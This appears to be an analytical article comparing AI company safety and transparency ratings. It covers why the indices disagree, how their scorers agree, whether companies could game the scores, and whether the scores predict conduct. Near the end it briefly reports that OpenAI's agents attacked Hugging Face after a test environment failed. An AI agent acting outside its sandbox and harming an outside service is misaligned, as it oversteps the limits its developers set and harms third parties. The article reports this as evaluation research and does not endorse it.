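1 − (6 × sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

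In one passage of the transparency paper, Wan and colleagues mistakenly give Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but these figures would not change the order.

Most of the 0.79 correlation comes from both measures ranking Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other five companies. Among those five, the correlation is only 0.2. The estimate is also imprecise because it covers only eight companies, with a standard approximation giving a 95% range from about 0.2 to 0.96. That approximation assumes the companies are a random sample, which they are not. Very small differences in score can also change the correlation. DeepSeek scored one point higher than Meta on transparency, and if their order had been reversed, the correlation would be 0.86.

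The two indices also describe different periods. Wan and colleagues scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, while the institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026. In the shorter time between the institute's Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect real changes in what the companies did. The winter edition would be a closer match in time, but the institute did not grade Mistral in it.

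### Why DeepSeek stands out

DeepSeek accounts for half of the total squared difference, and without it the correlation would be 0.93. The company lets anyone download its model, and it earned many of its transparency points for technical information. It met three of the four indicators on the model's basic properties and four of the nine on computing power, including the length and hardware of the final training run, while OpenAI met none of the thirteen.

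None of this helps a company much in the Safety Index, where no indicator covers training data or computing power. Even its "Information Sharing" domain covers other matters, such as system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), voluntary commitments and incident reporting. DeepSeek, which has published no safety framework, got a D− in Information Sharing, a D− for current harms and an F in the other four domains.

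The correlation between the two indices would fall to about 0.66 if the comparison covered only the topics they share. The transparency index has 17 indicators on these topics, which are risks, safeguards trained into the model, and monitoring after release. DeepSeek met two of them, which would put it sixth of the eight companies, close to its seventh place in the Safety Index. But Mistral, which came last in the Safety Index, met four and would rise to fourth. The difference in subject matter therefore explains DeepSeek's case but not the disagreement as a whole.

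### Two readings of the same documents

Both indices rely mainly on what companies publish or tell the researchers, so agreement between them means less than it would if they used separate evidence. A company with long, detailed system cards will tend to do well in both, whether or not the cards are accurate. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

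Some measures reuse evidence from others. The institute's panel graded safety frameworks using indicators and underlying evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but decided the grades itself. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both assessments, partly because the two groups of assessors read the same evidence. The institute also drew on a list of safety research kept by AI Lab Watch, a website that rates labs. Two of its safety benchmarks come from the Stanford centre that runs the transparency index. The institute mentions the first two editions of that index as related work, but not among the sources it incorporated.

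The institute also counts adoption itself toward its grades. Its Information Sharing domain includes whether a company filed a Hiroshima report, signed the EU Code of Practice and made the Seoul commitments. Using these grades to argue that companies that adopt outside frameworks are more open would therefore count adoption twice.

The Safety Index includes some evidence that companies don't control. Its panel saw benchmark results for the companies' models, along with news reports and lawsuits about harm. This evidence counted mainly toward current harms, one of six domains, so it had limited influence on the overall ranking.

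### Why the scores differ

Researchers can reach different scores because they measure different things. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but SaferAI gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says the scores differ because SaferAI assessed only the text of each company's framework. AI Lab Watch also considered model reports and safety research. Meta's framework set out specific threat scenarios and made more detailed commitments on monitoring after release, while Google's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI's score is therefore more useful for judging what Meta has promised, while AI Lab Watch's gives a broader view of its safety work.

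The companies' ranking also depends on how the indicators are weighted. Google finished six points ahead of OpenAI in the transparency index, which counts every indicator equally. But on the 17 indicators about risks, safeguards and monitoring, OpenAI earned 12 points and Google 6. Counting those indicators twice would tie the companies at 47, and any greater weight would put OpenAI ahead, as it is in the Safety Index. The institute sets no fixed weights within its domains and lets each expert decide what matters most. This lets experts use good judgement, but outsiders can't recalculate a grade under different weights.

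How the studies treat companies that disclose nothing is less visible in the results. Few companies say much about how they protect their model weights, and three groups of researchers handled this differently. Wang and colleagues gave companies that published nothing a zero. Wan and colleagues did the same but first gave companies a chance to disclose more. Anthropic and Google both earned the point in that study, although each had cited security as a reason for secrecy on other questions. The Future of Life Institute left the topic out because companies so rarely disclose it. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't say so would lose points in the first two studies but not in the third.

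Even members of one panel can interpret a lack of information differently. When the institute's experts assessed whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three companies got an F for governance.

### The parallel with sustainability ratings

Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance record (ESG) for much longer, and researchers have measured why those ratings disagree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, studied six prominent rating agencies, including MSCI and S&P Global. They sorted the agencies' indicators into one common set of categories, which allowed them to separate the causes of disagreement:

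- **Measurement (56%):** agencies assessed the same category differently.
- **Scope (38%):** agencies included different categories.
- **Weight (6%):** agencies gave the categories different importance.

These percentages can't be applied to AI, where there are far fewer companies and nobody appears to have done the same analysis. The cases of DeepSeek and Meta suggest that AI scores differ mainly in scope, which researchers could fix by agreeing on a list of topics. But the same fix would have left more than half of the disagreement between sustainability ratings, so it may not be enough for AI either.

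There are signs of the same problem in AI. Google met one of the transparency index's five indicators on risks, while Anthropic and OpenAI each met three. But the Safety Index panel gave all three a C+ for risk assessment. Google may have improved in the year between the two assessments, and the two sets of questions are not identical, but the panel may also have judged similar evidence more favorably.

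Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the company's scores in specific categories. The Safety Index could be vulnerable to this, since its experts know which company they are grading and have wide discretion. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains and Mistral fails five. A rater effect would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency for careful companies to be careful about most things. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The transparency index leaves less room for the effect because each point has a published rule.

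### Do scorers agree with one another?

Two of the AI studies report how often their scorers agreed before discussion. In the 2025 transparency index, scorers agreed 89.4% of the time, up from about 85% in each earlier edition. In the White House study, they agreed 75.6% of the time, a rate that Wang and colleagues call substantial.

Both figures overstate how well the scorers agreed, because two people awarding points at random would agree about half the time on yes-or-no questions like these. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the scorers closed. If we estimate chance agreement from the average scores, they closed roughly three-quarters of the gap for the transparency index and only half for the White House study. The scorers settled their remaining disagreements through discussion, and another team might have settled them differently. In the 2025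 transparency index, the two scorers initially disagreed on 138 answers, or more than ten per company, which is a lot when a single point separates DeepSeek from Meta.

SaferAI describes its checks but doesn't report how often its raters agreed. One researcher first assessed three of the four parts of each framework and another assessed the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed everything. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them. The Future of Life Institute publishes only average grades, so a C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that some gave a B and others a D.

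### Can companies game the scores?

None of these studies tests for gaming directly, but a company could write answers to match the graders' rules or adopt commitments it has little intention of keeping. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that public scoring may encourage promises made mainly for reputation, but it scores those promises as stated. A company could therefore earn credit for setting capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack the skill or independence to find problems.

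Signing an outside commitment takes even less effort. Four companies in the Safety Index had no safety framework of their own, and the only credit they got for written commitments in the safety-framework domain was for signing ones drafted by others, which one expert dismissed as "generic". The credit was small, and none of the four got more than a D−, so this kind of gaming doesn't seem to help much.

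SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and then ranked G42 third of twelve, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It discloses this role. A framework written with SaferAI's advice would naturally contain what SaferAI looks for, so the ranking need not reflect favouritism. But the score is weaker evidence about G42's own judgement than it would be if the company had worked alone.

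Fixed public rules are easier to game than expert judgement but also easier to check. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single standard for sustainability ratings partly because companies could manipulate it. Wan and colleagues changed their questions in 2025, which makes it harder for companies to prepare but also harder to compare scores over time. SaferAI, by contrast, plans to keep its method fixed.

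### Do scores predict conduct?

None of these studies checks whether companies with higher scores later behave better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* states as an assumption that better frameworks could substantially improve safety.

xAI's case shows why the assumption needs testing. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. SaferAI's method penalises vague language, so removing them should have lowered xAI's score. But the score measures only how vague the final text is, and readers could not learn from it that Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds.

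OpenAI is a more awkward case for the Safety Index. The panel judged it the best at risk assessment of the nine companies it graded, based on evidence up to early June 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the next month. One incident can't show that the ranking was wrong, since OpenAI may still have been more careful than the others. The panel's written comments were more useful than the grade. The panel criticised OpenAI for completing external testing only after a period of broad internal use, and recommended assessing the risks of that use first. This criticism was about the right stage of development, although the attack involved a failed test environment, which is not quite the same problem.

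A proper test of the measures would need an outcome for them to predict. Lenders can check credit ratings against which borrowers default. In a later summary of the sustainability research, Berg (2025) argues that ESG ratings have no single outcome to predict, so they will continue to diverge. Safety has no such outcome either, and incident counts depend too much on companies' candour to serve as one. Narrower outcomes would work better. For instance, researchers could check whether companies with higher framework scores are more likely to publish a model report on the day of release, or less likely to weaken a commitment in the following year. With only about a dozen companies to study, they would probably need several years of results to tell a real relationship from chance.
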